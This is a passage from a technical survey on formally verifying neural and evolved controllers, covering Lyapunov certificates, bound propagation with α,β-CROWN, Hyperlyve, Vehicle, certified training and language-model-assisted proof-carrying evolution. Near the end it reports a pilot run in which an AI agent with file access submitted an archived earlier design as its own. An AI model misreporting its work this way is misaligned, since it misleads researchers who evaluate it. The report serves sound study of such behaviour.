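The evolved law for the same mass, $u = -x_1 - x_2 + x_1^2x_2$, is a short polynomial, yet the mass diverges to infinity if it starts at rest 3 units from the origin. Under the neural policy, the mass does not diverge from any starting point. This policy is easy to verify because each neuron takes only one of the two variables, so the position term cancels in $\dot V$. If the second neuron took $x_2 + 0.3x_1$ instead of $x_2$, $\dot V$ would be $-x_2\tanh(x_2 + 0.3x_1)$, which is positive at $x_1 = -1$, $x_2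 = 0.1$. The linearised loop would still be stable, but proving anything about a region would require a different Lyapunov function. In a trained network, every neuron usually mixes all the measurements, and there may be hundreds of neurons. This size and lack of structure make a proof difficult, rather than the use of a neural network in itself.

### Bounding a network over a box

For larger networks, software calculates guaranteed limits on the output over a whole box of inputs. A one-dimensional example is small enough to work through. The state is a single number $x$, and at each step the policy adds $-0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ to it:

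$$x^+ = x - 0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Only the first ReLU is active when $x$ is positive, and only the second when $x$ is negative. In both cases $x^+ = 0.5x$, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates a range for each term and adds the ranges. Here $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, the second term in $[-0.5, 0]$ and the third in $[0, 0.5]$, so the sum lies in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. This range contains every possible value of the sum but is three times too wide, because the method treats the three terms as independent even though they all contain the same $x$. The upper end of 1.5 would require $x = 1$ in the first term and $x = -1$ in the third.

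In reachability analysis, the error grows because the computed range after one step is the input to the next. Interval arithmetic widens the range by a factor of 1.5 at each step, giving ±58 after ten steps, while the true range is ±0.001.

Linear relaxation keeps $x$ as a symbol and replaces each ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. If the input of a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, then

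$$\alpha x \le \mathrm{relu}(x) \le 0.5x + 0.5$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second ReLU satisfies the same inequality with $-x$ in place of $x$. With $\alpha = 0$, substituting these lines gives $0.75x - 0.25 \le x^+ \le 0.75x + 0.25$, so the range is $[-1, 1]$. With $\alpha = 1$, the bounds become $0.25x \pm 0.25$ and the range is $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to them.

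An exact range still doesn't prove stability. At $x = 0.1$, the bounds allow any next state between −0.225 and 0.275, so they don't rule out the state moving further from the target. Splitting the box at zero solves this. On $[0, 1]$ the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, so neither needs a relaxation and the software obtains $x^+ = 0.5x$. It obtains the same result on $[-1, 0]$. The function $V = x^2$ therefore falls to a quarter of its value at every step, from any starting point in $[-1, 1]$.

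The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how α,β-CROWN does this for a network with many layers. It starts from the output, a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. To find a lower limit, it replaces each activation that has a positive weight with its lower line and each that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then writes the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain. One pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient. The software also has enclosing lines for multiplication, division, sines and other operations, so the engineer can include the plant model and the Lyapunov function in the same calculation.

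If the limits are too loose to decide the question, the software cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, a procedure called branch and bound. It can cut the longest side, or the side along which the limit changes most, measured as the slope times the width. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number needed can grow very fast with the number of states. Ten pieces per axis make 100 boxes for two states, 10,000 for four and 10 billion for ten. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by splitting only where the limits are inconclusive, but a large region with many states can still produce too many boxes to check.

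### Turning bounds into a stability proof

A Lyapunov proof covers a level set $V < \rho$, while the verifier accepts only boxes. Requiring $V$ to fall in the whole box would often fail even for a good certificate, since the corners may lie outside the region of attraction. Li and colleagues instead give the verifier a condition with two alternatives. For every state $x$ in the box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or the next state $x^+$ is also in the box and

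$$V(x^+) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number. If $V$ is also positive everywhere except at the target, every start in the box with $V < \rho$ stays in that set and converges to the target. When time is continuous, the motion must also point inwards wherever the level set touches a face of the box.

The software can include disturbances as extra inputs. Suppose a disturbance adds at most $\nu$ in each step to the value $V$ would otherwise have. If $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, the state can't leave the level set, but it may not settle exactly at the target.

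Proving safety alone requires only a weaker certificate, such as a barrier function $h$ that is positive inside the permitted set and zero on its edge. If the closed loop satisfies $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ throughout the set for some positive $\alpha$, then $h$ can shrink towards zero but never cross it, so a state that starts inside the set stays there.

In practice, the software looks for a violation before it attempts a proof. It follows the gradient from many starting points towards states that break the condition. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole box and then starts to split. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. The engineer should simulate the loop from any counterexample found.

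### Listing the linear pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its neurons switches on or off. It therefore divides the state space into pieces with flat faces, each with its own linear formula. The one-dimensional example has two pieces, which were separated by splitting at zero. Software can list all the pieces of a larger network and examine them one at a time.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a Lyapunov function that is itself a ReLU network. The program of the same name starts in one linear piece of the function and crosses each of that piece's faces in turn. Crossing a face switches at least one neuron on or off, which gives the formula for the piece on the other side. The program works layer by layer. The second layer of neurons divides each piece from the first layer separately, so many processors can work at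 once without coordinating.

Inside one piece the slope of $V$ is constant, which makes both Lyapunov conditions easier to check. A linear function on a piece with flat faces takes its lowest value at a corner, so $V$ is positive throughout the piece if it is positive at every corner. The target, where $V$ is zero, must be a corner. The rate $\dot V$ is a fixed vector multiplied by the plant's motion, so the only nonlinearity left is in the plant and the controller. Hyperlyve checks the condition on $\dot V$ with linear relaxation and branch and bound. Only $V$ has to be a ReLU network, so the controller can use tanh or another smooth activation.

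Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. If the function is wrong, a counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. For randomly chosen weights, the number of pieces should in theory grow roughly as $m^p/p!$ for $m$ neurons and $p$ inputs. Actual counts vary widely. A trained lunar-landing network with two layers of 64 neurons and eight inputs had 734 pieces in its domain, and Hyperlyve listed them in under five seconds. A network for an aircraft rejoining a formation, with two layers of 256 neurons and also eight inputs, had 6.4 million pieces, which Hyperlyve listed in 16 minutes. Two competing programs failed to finish that case within an hour.

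### Sizes and times in 2026

The main public test of these programs is an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every entry on cloud computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026, against twelve other tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

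The competition's benchmark for Lyapunov stability of neural controllers is small, with one network of 275 parameters and six inputs. Tools have to decide 80 properties within a total time limit of 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds each. The lunar-landing policy trained by Guo and colleagues has about 36 times as many weights. A second benchmark on certificates for control systems, cersyve, has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, but the properties checked there concern only the network, not the aircraft's motion.

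Progress on the Lyapunov problems has been fast. In the 2025 report, the α,β-CROWN team says that a new technique for discarding parts of a box more than halves both the problem size and the running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. All three checked the same valid Lyapunov functions. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two ran on a data-centre graphics processor. The last column adds the time Hyperlyve needed to train the Lyapunov function.

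| Closed loop | States | Neural controller | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve | Hyperlyve with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s | 11 s |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143 s | 3,194 s |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | none | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s | 43 s |
| Epidemic in 5 places | 5 | none | 139.7 s | over 1 h | 3.2 s | 10 s |
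| Epidemic in 10 places | 10 | none | over 1 h | over 1 h | about 3 s | 77 s |

Only the pendulum and the arm have neural controllers. The ten-state result shows that Hyperlyve can handle that many dimensions when the equations are simple and the Lyapunov network is small (24 neurons), but not that it could verify a neural policy with ten inputs. The arm is the most relevant case. Its proof covers states within about 0.39 radians of the target in each joint angle and 0.39 radians per second in each joint speed, and finding and checking the Lyapunov function took most of an hour.

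The comparison also favours Hyperlyve in one respect, because its own training loop produced the Lyapunov functions, all of which are ReLU networks. Earlier work with α,β-CROWN has often used smooth networks.

Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve certifies the whole given box, while some rival programs certify only a region of attraction they discover themselves. This overstates the difference, because a Lyapunov function that falls throughout a box doesn't prove that every start in the box returns. One of their test systems is

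$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2,$$

on the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), $x_1$ rises at 90 units per second and leaves the box immediately. It reaches about 8,100 before it returns. The loop is in fact stable from every start, but a function checked only inside the box contains no information about this excursion. The certified starts are those in a level set that fits inside the box.

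The programs also exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, which needs a separate linear analysis. Hyperlyve excludes only states within $10^{-6}$ of the target. Its developers report excluded radii of about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$ for two programs based on the dReal solver, and about 0.1, on a rescaled measure, for a method based on α,β-CROWN.

### Joining a network proof to a proof about the plant

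Reachability programs that simulate the network and the plant together usually give guarantees for a limited time, rarely more than a few hundred steps. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the problem to remove this limit. The engineer finds a condition on the network alone and proves that any controller meeting it keeps the plant safe. An interactive theorem prover checks every step of this proof. Separately, a neural network verifier checks that the network meets the condition. Their language, Vehicle, translates the condition for both programs so that the two proofs refer to the same statement.

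Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind can shift by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The network takes the current and the previous sensor reading, $s$ and $s_{\text{prev}}$, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The condition on the network $N$ is

$$|N(s, s_{\text{prev}}) + 2s - s_{\text{prev}}| < 1.25 \quad\text{whenever}\quad |s| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s_{\text{prev}}| \le 3.25.$$

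In other words, the network must stay within 1.25 of the linear law $-2s + s_{\text{prev}}$. The proof for the plant is short enough to do by hand. According to the model, the next position equals twice the current position, minus the previous position, plus the network's command, plus the shift in the wind. If the command is the linear law plus an error $\eta$, the positions cancel and

$$\text{next position} = \text{wind shift} + \eta + e_{\text{prev}} - 2e,$$

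where $e$ and $e_{\text{prev}}$ are the current and previous sensor errors. The size of this sum is less than $1 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3$. The next reading therefore can't exceed 3.25, so the condition on the network applies again at the following step, and so on forever. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, it never gets 3 units away from it.

Only the condition on the network needs a neural network verifier, and that condition has two inputs regardless of the number of future steps. Daggitt and colleagues proved this result in four theorem provers.

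The second example is a drug-dosing device whose network has five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The drug already in the blood plus the peak added by the new dose must never exceed the safe limit. The solver Marabou proved this for the network over ranges of patient age, weight, temperature and other measurements. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the prover Rocq then shows that the concentration stays below the limit after any number of doses. The proof treats the body as a single volume of blood and requires each dose to reach its peak before the next one is given.

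Daggitt and colleagues trained this network to show that the condition can be met, not to treat patients. A device that always gives a dose of zero would also pass, since the requirement only rules out an overdose. A usable specification would also need a lower limit on the drug's concentration.

### Errors in the verifiers

Vehicle passes the verifier's result to the theorem prover as an assumption, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation would invalidate the whole proof. Verifiers do make errors. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, an incorrect proof loses no points.

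Rounding makes the decision harder because verifiers generally reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that, under this rule, one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly, and a counterexample whose output missed by at most $10^{-4}$ still earned points but no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. For a controller, a practical safeguard is to require $V$ to fall by more than the largest possible rounding error.

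Yarbrough and colleagues found that RPM, an earlier program for listing ReLU pieces, returns wrong results when many neurons switch at the same point, as happens at the target in the networks without constant offsets that engineers build for control. Hyperlyve handles this case, but it skips any piece too thin to contain a ball of a set size. Its proof of correctness assumes that the program finds every piece, so a counterexample could in principle lie in a piece that it skipped.

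Other tools have modes that don't guarantee a correct answer. SobolBox, an entrant in 2025 and 2026, can report a property as proven after searching for violations and finding none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Its second place is good evidence that it works on the benchmark problems, but an approval authority would need a reason to trust its proofs on a new network.

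Researchers are working on solvers that output a proof for an independent, much simpler program to check. Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect such solvers to Vehicle. Until then, an engineer can run two verifiers that use different methods and compare the limits they compute with many simulated outputs. Any output outside those limits reveals an error.

### How far this is from camera inputs

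None of the closed-loop proofs above involves a camera. The arm's controller takes four measurements and the drug device takes five, while a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Halving each number's range just once would produce 2^3072 boxes, a count with 925 digits.

Verifiers do handle image networks in other settings. The 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In such problems, the verifier typically checks whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's answer. These changes switch relatively few neurons on or off, so the relaxations can stay tight. A stability proof, by contrast, has to cover every image the camera could produce in the operating region.

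A Lyapunov condition refers to positions and speeds, so the proof also needs a model of what the camera would show in each state. One approach is to train a generator network that produces the image from a few numbers, connect it to the network under test, and verify both together. A VNN-COMP benchmark includes such a generator, which draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance. It has only five inputs, the distance and a few numbers that vary the scene, although the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The checks concern single images, not the motion of a car.

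TaxiNet is a network from research on controllers that steer by images. Yarbrough and colleagues tested a version with two inputs, and Hyperlyve listed its 280,217 pieces in 78 seconds. With so few inputs, a closed-loop proof looks possible, but it would cover only the images the generator can draw. It would not cover rain on the lens or an unfamiliar runway marking.

A more modest option is to verify the part of the system after the camera. A perception network estimates the position, and the proof about the controller allows for a stated error in that estimate.

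### When a proof fails

If the verifier runs out of time, the engineer can shrink the region by lowering $\rho$. In the smaller level set, fewer neurons switch and the straight lines fit more closely. The proof then covers fewer starting states, and the rest need tests or a fallback controller.

A smaller network is another option. Only ReLUs that switch between on and off within a box need relaxation, so a policy with fewer neurons usually gives tighter bounds and needs less splitting. The engineer has to retrain the policy and check that it still performs well enough. Training the policy together with its certificate can also produce a network that is easier to verify.

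The third option is to replace the network with an explicit law that imitates it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced an influential version of this, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER trains a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, on the network's commands. It then runs the tree in the simulator, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on the larger data set. States where a wrong command would lose a lot of reward get more weight. VIPER produced a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of Pong and a provably stable tree for balancing a pole on a cart. Another tree played Atari Pong, but it used the positions of the ball and paddles rather than the screen image, so the method did not remove the camera problem.

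The two-neuron policy shows what extraction can gain and what it leaves open. The clipped law

$$u = -\mathrm{clip}(x_1, \pm 2) - \mathrm{clip}(x_2, \pm 1),$$

where clip limits its argument to the stated range, has the same gains near the target and the same limits far from it. The proof by hand works again if the first term of $V$ is the energy stored in the clipped spring. $V$ then changes at the rate $-x_2\,\mathrm{clip}(x_2, \pm 1)$, which is never positive, so this law also returns the mass from every start.

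However, the clipped law and the network, neither of which ever commands more than 3 units, can differ by up to 0.72 units. The new proof therefore applies only if the clipped law replaces the network, and the clipped law's performance needs testing again. A tree with many branches also changes its command abruptly at the boundaries between them, so it needs the same switching checks as any evolved law made of "if" statements.

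## Checking during the search or training, or only afterwards

An engineer can verify only the best candidate after the search ends, or check candidates during the search and use the results to decide which to keep. Waiting until the end lets the search explore more control laws, but the best one may be impossible to certify.

The sliding mass shows how this happens. Suppose it starts at rest 1 m from its target, under the speed limit that Jain and colleagues use for spacecraft docking, which is 0.2 m/s at the target plus 0.5 m/s for every metre of distance. The law $u = -x_1 - 3x_2$ works well in simulation. It brings the mass to within 2 cm of the target in 11 seconds, and the speed in m/s never exceeds 0.39 times the distance in metres.

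A quadratic certificate for this law would be a function

$$V = a x_1^2 + 2b x_1x_2 + x_2^2$$

that never rises, with a level set $V \le c$ that contains the start and respects the speed limit. Containing the start requires $c \ge a$. At the target the set reaches a speed of $\sqrt c$, so $c$ can be at most 0.04, and so can $a$. Along the motion,

$$\dot V = -2b\,x_1^2 - 2(1 + 3b - a)\,x_1x_2 - (6 - 2b)\,x_2^2,$$

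which is never positive only if $(1+3b-a)^2 \le 4b(3-b)$. When $a$ is at most 0.04, the left side exceeds the right by at least 0.17 for every positive $b$, and a $b$ of zero or less fails too. No quadratic certificate exists.

The law is still safe. The states with $0 \le x_1 \le 1$ and $-0.4x_1 \le x_2 \le 0$ form a triangle, which is not a level set of a quadratic function. The motion never points outwards on any of the triangle's edges, so a mass that starts inside stays inside, below the speed limit.

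The gentler law $u = -0.15x_1 - 0.8x_2$ has a quadratic certificate, $V = 0.04x_1^2 + 0.38x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, but takes 16 seconds to come within 2 cm. Ranking by simulated docking time therefore places the law without a certificate above the gentler one, but a search that accepts only laws with quadratic certificates can never return it.

### Propose, check, add the failure, repeat

Counterexample-guided synthesis is a common way to check during the search. Software proposes a control law, a certificate or both, and a checker looks for a state where the certificate's conditions fail. If it finds one, every later proposal must also satisfy the conditions at that state. The search ends when the checker proves that the current proposal has no such state.

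Suppose the law is $u = -x_1 - x_2$ and the candidate certificates are $V = x_1^2 + 2p\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ with an unknown number $p$ between −1 and 1. Then

$$\dot V = -2p\,x_1^2 - 2p\,x_1x_2 - (2 - 2p)\,x_2^2.$$

The software first tries $p = 0$. The checker returns the state $(1, 0)$, where $V$ doesn't fall, and this state rules out every $p$ that isn't positive. The software next tries $p = 0.9$, which fails at $(1, -4)$, where $V$ rises at a rate of 2.2. Substituting that state into the formula shows that $p$ must be below 0.84. The software then tries 0.42, and the checker proves that $V$ falls everywhere except at the target, so the certificate is valid.

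A state where a neural network fails does not translate into a simple limit on the network's weights. Instead, the software adds the state to the training data and trains the network further. This may fix one failure and create another elsewhere, so the loop of checking and retraining may not end.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a policy and a control Lyapunov function together. A control Lyapunov function is an energy-like function that some available command can lower at every state except the target. Joint training from random weights often fails, so the policy first learns to imitate a conventional linear law. The Lyapunov network then trains against this policy, and finally both train together. Every ten passes, a gradient search looks for states where $V$ rises and adds them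 to the training data.

At the end of each round, a slower verifier divides the region into cells and calculates an upper limit on the rise of $V$ in each one. If the limit is negative in every cell, the round succeeds. Otherwise, the failures go into the next round's data.

The network's structure can supply part of the proof. In the best of their designs, $V$ is half the squared length of a vector that the network computes, and the network is built to keep this length between 0.5 and 2 times the state's distance from the target. $V$ is therefore positive everywhere except at the target, whatever the weights, and the verifier only has to check that $V$ decreases as the system moves. On an inverted pendulum, all five training runs of this design passed verification in the first round, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

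The design also certified more starting states on the pendulum, with an average area of 132 (radians times radians per second), compared with 60 for a plain quadratic function and 40 for the ordinary network. After training, the software checked successive rings outside the original region without changing any weights, and the areas grew to 821, 324 and 194, respectively. On a second problem, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic function certified a larger average area after this extension, 56 compared with 24 for the structured network.

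Both problems are easy. Each has two states, the policies have 177 weights, and the pendulum's motor is eight times as strong as needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The verifier also skips a small neighbourhood of the target, so the proof doesn't show that the state settles there.

### Training against the verifier's bound

Li and colleagues point out that counterexample-guided training usually needs carefully chosen initial weights, and that the finished network may still be hard to verify.

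Certified training includes verification bounds in the training loss. For a box of states, α,β-CROWN calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the margin by which the certificate condition holds. This limit is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient-based training can raise it. The loss is the average amount by which the limits fall below zero across all boxes. If the limit for a box stays negative, the software splits the box. Counterexamples can also remain in the loss as an additional safeguard. On a planar quadrotor model, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

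This makes training favour policies that the verifier can bound tightly, which may not be the ones that perform best. A policy that already satisfies the condition everywhere in a box still incurs a loss if the computed limit is negative, so training continues to change it.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* applies certified training to a quadrotor with ten states. The certificate is a contraction metric, a measure of distance that can vary with the state. Under this metric, any two motions of the closed loop move closer together at a guaranteed rate. This suits tracking because the planned flight is one of those motions. Two networks, one for the policy and one for the metric, are trained on the same loss. If the loss reaches zero on a region, the proof for that region is complete.

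The loss comes from a matrix that must satisfy an eigenvalue condition at every state. The software calculates a range for each entry over a box of states. For a ten-by-ten matrix, checking every combination of the endpoints of these ranges would take $2^{100}$ eigenvalue calculations. A theorem from 1994 reduces this to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

How the formula is written also matters, because the bounding method treats repeated terms as independent. In a one-dimensional example, the usual form of the condition gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive, while an algebraically equivalent form gives −5 to 0, which proves contraction.

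Training started on a region 1% of the final size and enlarged it by one percentage point whenever the loss reached zero. After 644 seconds on a desktop graphics card, the certified region covered positions up to 10 m and speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, with roll and pitch up to 22.5°.

The guarantee lasts only while the motions and the shortest paths between them, as measured by the metric, stay inside this region. The method doesn't prove that they do, so it doesn't show that the quadrotor returns from every state there. Some simulated flights left the region but came back.

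The paper gives a simple test that guarantees a starting state qualifies. A ball around the planned flight must fit inside the region, and the starting state must lie within one seventh of that ball's radius. For a quadrotor hovering in the middle of the region, the 22.5° (0.39 radian) limit on roll and pitch caps the ball's radius at 0.39. If only the position is off, the guarantee therefore covers starting errors of up to about 5.5 cm. The true set is probably larger, but finding it requires computing shortest paths under the metric. The training also ignored limits on the commands.

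### Proof-carrying evolution

Verdier and Mazo evolved controllers and certificates together in 2017. Jain and colleagues (October 2026) use a similar loop, in which language models propose some of the candidates, and call it proof-carrying evolution. The name comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the recipient checks before running it.

In the docking problem, the state $z$ holds two positions and two velocities relative to the target. The control law is $u = Kz$, with eight gains in $K$. The certificate is $V = z^\top P z$ with $P = LL^\top$, where $L$ is a triangular matrix with ten free entries and a positive diagonal, which makes $V$ positive away from the target. A candidate sets all 18 numbers, so the proposer chooses the law and the certificate together.

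The checker then establishes four properties:

- $V$ shrinks by at least a fixed factor $\rho$ in every one-second step.
- Every state with $V$ below some level $c$ obeys the speed limit.
- The three starting states of the mission lie below that level.
- The spacecraft comes within 0.02 of the target after at most $N$ steps and stays there.

The last property follows from the others. If $V \ge \alpha\|z\|^2$ and $V \le c_0$ at the starting states, then $\alpha\|z\|^2 \le \rho^n c_0$ after $n$ steps. $N$ is the first $n$ at which this bound guarantees $\|z\| \le 0.02$, meaning a distance of at most 2 cm from the target and a speed of at most 2 cm/s. The search tries to minimize $N$, so it improves the guarantee rather than the docking time in a simulation.

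The first two conditions, written as matrices, ask whether a quadratic expression can ever be negative. The checker rewrites the expression as a weighted sum of squares, for example

$$2x^2 + 2xy + 2y^2 = 2\left(x + \tfrac12 y\right)^2 + \tfrac32 y^2.$$

If all the weights are positive, the expression is positive everywhere except at zero. If any weight is zero or negative, the checker rejects the candidate. It calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't turn a failure into a pass. Each check takes milliseconds. Exactness also matters for $N$, because for $\rho = 0.99996$, ordinary computer logarithms gave 10,000 steps in a case that requires 10,001.

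For the best run of each search method, a program also writes a proof for Lean, an interactive theorem prover. The squares and weights are already in the file, so Lean only has to confirm them. A separate audit checks that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. An early version of this audit read Lean's printed report, which a file can forge, and accepted a proof of a false statement. The current version queries Lean directly.

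Each run keeps a population of 28 candidates for 24 generations, with the six elite candidates serving as parents. Most new candidates come from random mutation. In half of these, the software changes the gains and then solves the Lyapunov equation for a matching certificate. Every third generation, a language model receives the elite's numbers and scores and proposes eight more candidates, about one in eight overall. Because the models only choose numbers, the results provide no evidence about verifying control programs that language models write from scratch.

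### Keeping certified designs or ignoring them

Jain and colleagues tested whether checking during the search matters by running mutation alone, without language models, and ranking candidates by a simulated cost. The cost adds up thrust, speed-limit violations, docking time and final miss distance over flights from the three starting states. They ran the search twenty times from populations in which 144 of the 560 initial designs had a valid certificate.

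| Search ranked by simulated cost | New designs | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| No attention to certificates | 10,120 | 0 |
| Half the elite places reserved for certified designs | 10,120 | 515 |

Without the reservation, the certified designs disappeared from the population after the first generation. The mutation method and the score were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the selection rule.

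Mutation changes both the law and its certificate, so the unrestricted search may have found good laws with poor certificates. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for fresh certificates for the 9,399 new designs that were numerically stable. Solving the Lyapunov equation with eight different weightings certified none of them. A stronger method, which uses convex optimisation to look for a certificate at twenty different rates of decrease, certified two after 3.7 hours of computing. The better of the two has a respectable docking bound of 88 steps, so a certificate found after the search isn't necessarily weak.

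The other 9,397 laws may still be safe. All the methods looked for quadratic certificates, and the fast law for the sliding mass is safe without having one. In a similar docking case from Jain and colleagues, a standard linear law with high gains was provably stable and stayed within the speed limit in simulation, yet no level of $V$ both contained the starting states and respected that limit.

The experiment also used only one cost function and simulated only three flights per evaluation. Simulating more starting states might have kept the search closer to laws that can be certified and so narrowed the gap. Even so, the result is strong evidence that, on this problem, an engineer who postpones the check until after the search should expect to find no law that can be certified.

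Reserving elite places for certified designs keeps them in the search but does not necessarily improve their guarantees. When half the places were reserved but designs were still ranked by simulated cost, the runs ended at a median certified bound of 344 steps. Ranking by the certified bound gave a median of 152 steps.

### How much the language models contributed

The main campaigns compared four language models with classical methods on docking, pursuit and attitude problems, with twenty runs per method. Lower scores are better for docking and pursuit. The pursuit score is how close to the target the pursuer is guaranteed to end up, whatever the target does. In the attitude problem, a spacecraft has to turn to a required orientation. The score is the largest pointing error from which the certificate covers the spacecraft when it starts at rest, so higher is better.

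| Method (median) | Docking bound (steps) | Pursuit radius | Attitude (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.0286 | 105.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.0296 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.0299 | 102.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.0401 | 99.9 |
| Random mutation only | 152 | 0.0414 | 98.7 |
| Best standard classical method | 52 | 0.0339 | 105.2 |
| Classical certificate optimiser | 40 | 0.0286 | not run |
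| Hand-tuned law | none | none | 126.9 |

On docking, Astra and Sol beat the best standard method in all twenty runs. That method chose its certificates by a general rule, without optimising them for the docking bound. After the main campaigns, Jain and colleagues added a classical optimiser that targets the bound directly. It alternates between finding the best certificate for a fixed law and improving the law for a fixed certificate. Its median of 40 steps is statistically indistinguishable from those of the two leading models, and it needed a median of three minutes of solver time. The language models' advantage over the standard methods came mostly from better certificates, which a conventional program can also find.

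Pursuit gave a similar result. Astra kept a 0.2% lead over the optimiser until a finer version of a textbook method closed the gap. The ranking of the pursuit designs also changes under a more accurate model of the thrusters. Astra proposed its final pursuit design in its first batch in all twenty runs, and the experiments can't show whether it derived the design or reproduced it from memory.

For attitude control, the searches started from deliberately weak designs, with a median best score of 88.1°. Checking a candidate is harder here because the condition is a fourth-degree polynomial in twelve variables. The software checked candidates in ordinary rounded arithmetic during the search, then repeated the check in exact arithmetic for the 158 winners, all of which passed.

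Every median in the table fell at least 21° short of the hand-tuned law. When Opus wrote all the proposals in an additional experiment, its median rose to 115.7°. One of these runs reached 128.2°, slightly beyond the hand-tuned law, though its certificate guarantees a slower return to the target. Sol's median fell to 93.7° in the same role because its proposals were nearly identical.

In a further study, Jain and colleagues let language models run the whole docking search, including writing code to explore designs. In a pilot run, an agent that could read the project's files found a design archived from an earlier experiment and submitted it as its own, with all 24 stored numbers identical. When they hid the files and repeated the run, it ended with a provisional bound 2.6 times worse. They discarded the first run and isolated the later ones.

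The copied design had passed the checker because its certificate was valid. A proof checker keeps engineers from accepting a false guarantee, but they can still misjudge how well a search method works.

### The price of checking inside the loop

The best-documented drawback of checking during the search or training is that it narrows the choice of control laws. Proof-carrying evolution can check a candidate in milliseconds because every docking law is linear and every certificate is quadratic. The attitude laws also have a fixed form, with 15 adjustable gains. No similar ready-made check exists for an evolved program with branches.

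Optimising a guarantee can also make typical performance worse. When language models ran the docking search, the runs that minimised the certified bound ended with simulated costs between 1.99 and 3.57, and most of them ended with bounds between 56 and 80 steps. The runs that minimised the simulated cost, while still returning only certified designs, ended with costs between 0.73 and 1.99 but bounds between 205 and 7,224 steps.

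Jain and colleagues don't report how low the cost could go without any certificate, so how much the certificate requirement raises the cost is unknown. The standard linear law that they couldn't certify has a cost of 1.31, compared with about 0.75 for the best certified designs. But that law was designed for a different cost, so it isn't the best that an unrestricted search could do.

The clearest figure for neural policies still comes from Junnarkar and colleagues, whose networks earned about a quarter less reward when they had to keep a certified disk margin throughout training.

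A loose check can also steer the search in the wrong direction. In early docking runs, the software ranked designs by a cruder estimate of the bound, which gave 13,191 steps for one mutated design and 9,484 for one of Astra's. When Jain and colleagues calculated the bound directly, the order reversed, with 181 steps for the mutated design and 535 for Astra's. Such an error matters more during the search, where the check determines which designs become parents, than at the end, where it would only have made the winner's bound pessimistic.

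A search that keeps certified designs needs some at the start. When Jain and colleagues halved the docking speed limit, only one of ten starting populations contained a certified design. The neural methods have the same difficulty, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli begin by imitating a linear law, and the quadrotor training begins with a region 1% of its final size. An engineer can start the search from a conservative hand-designed law that already has a certificate.

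## Checking the assumptions behind a proof

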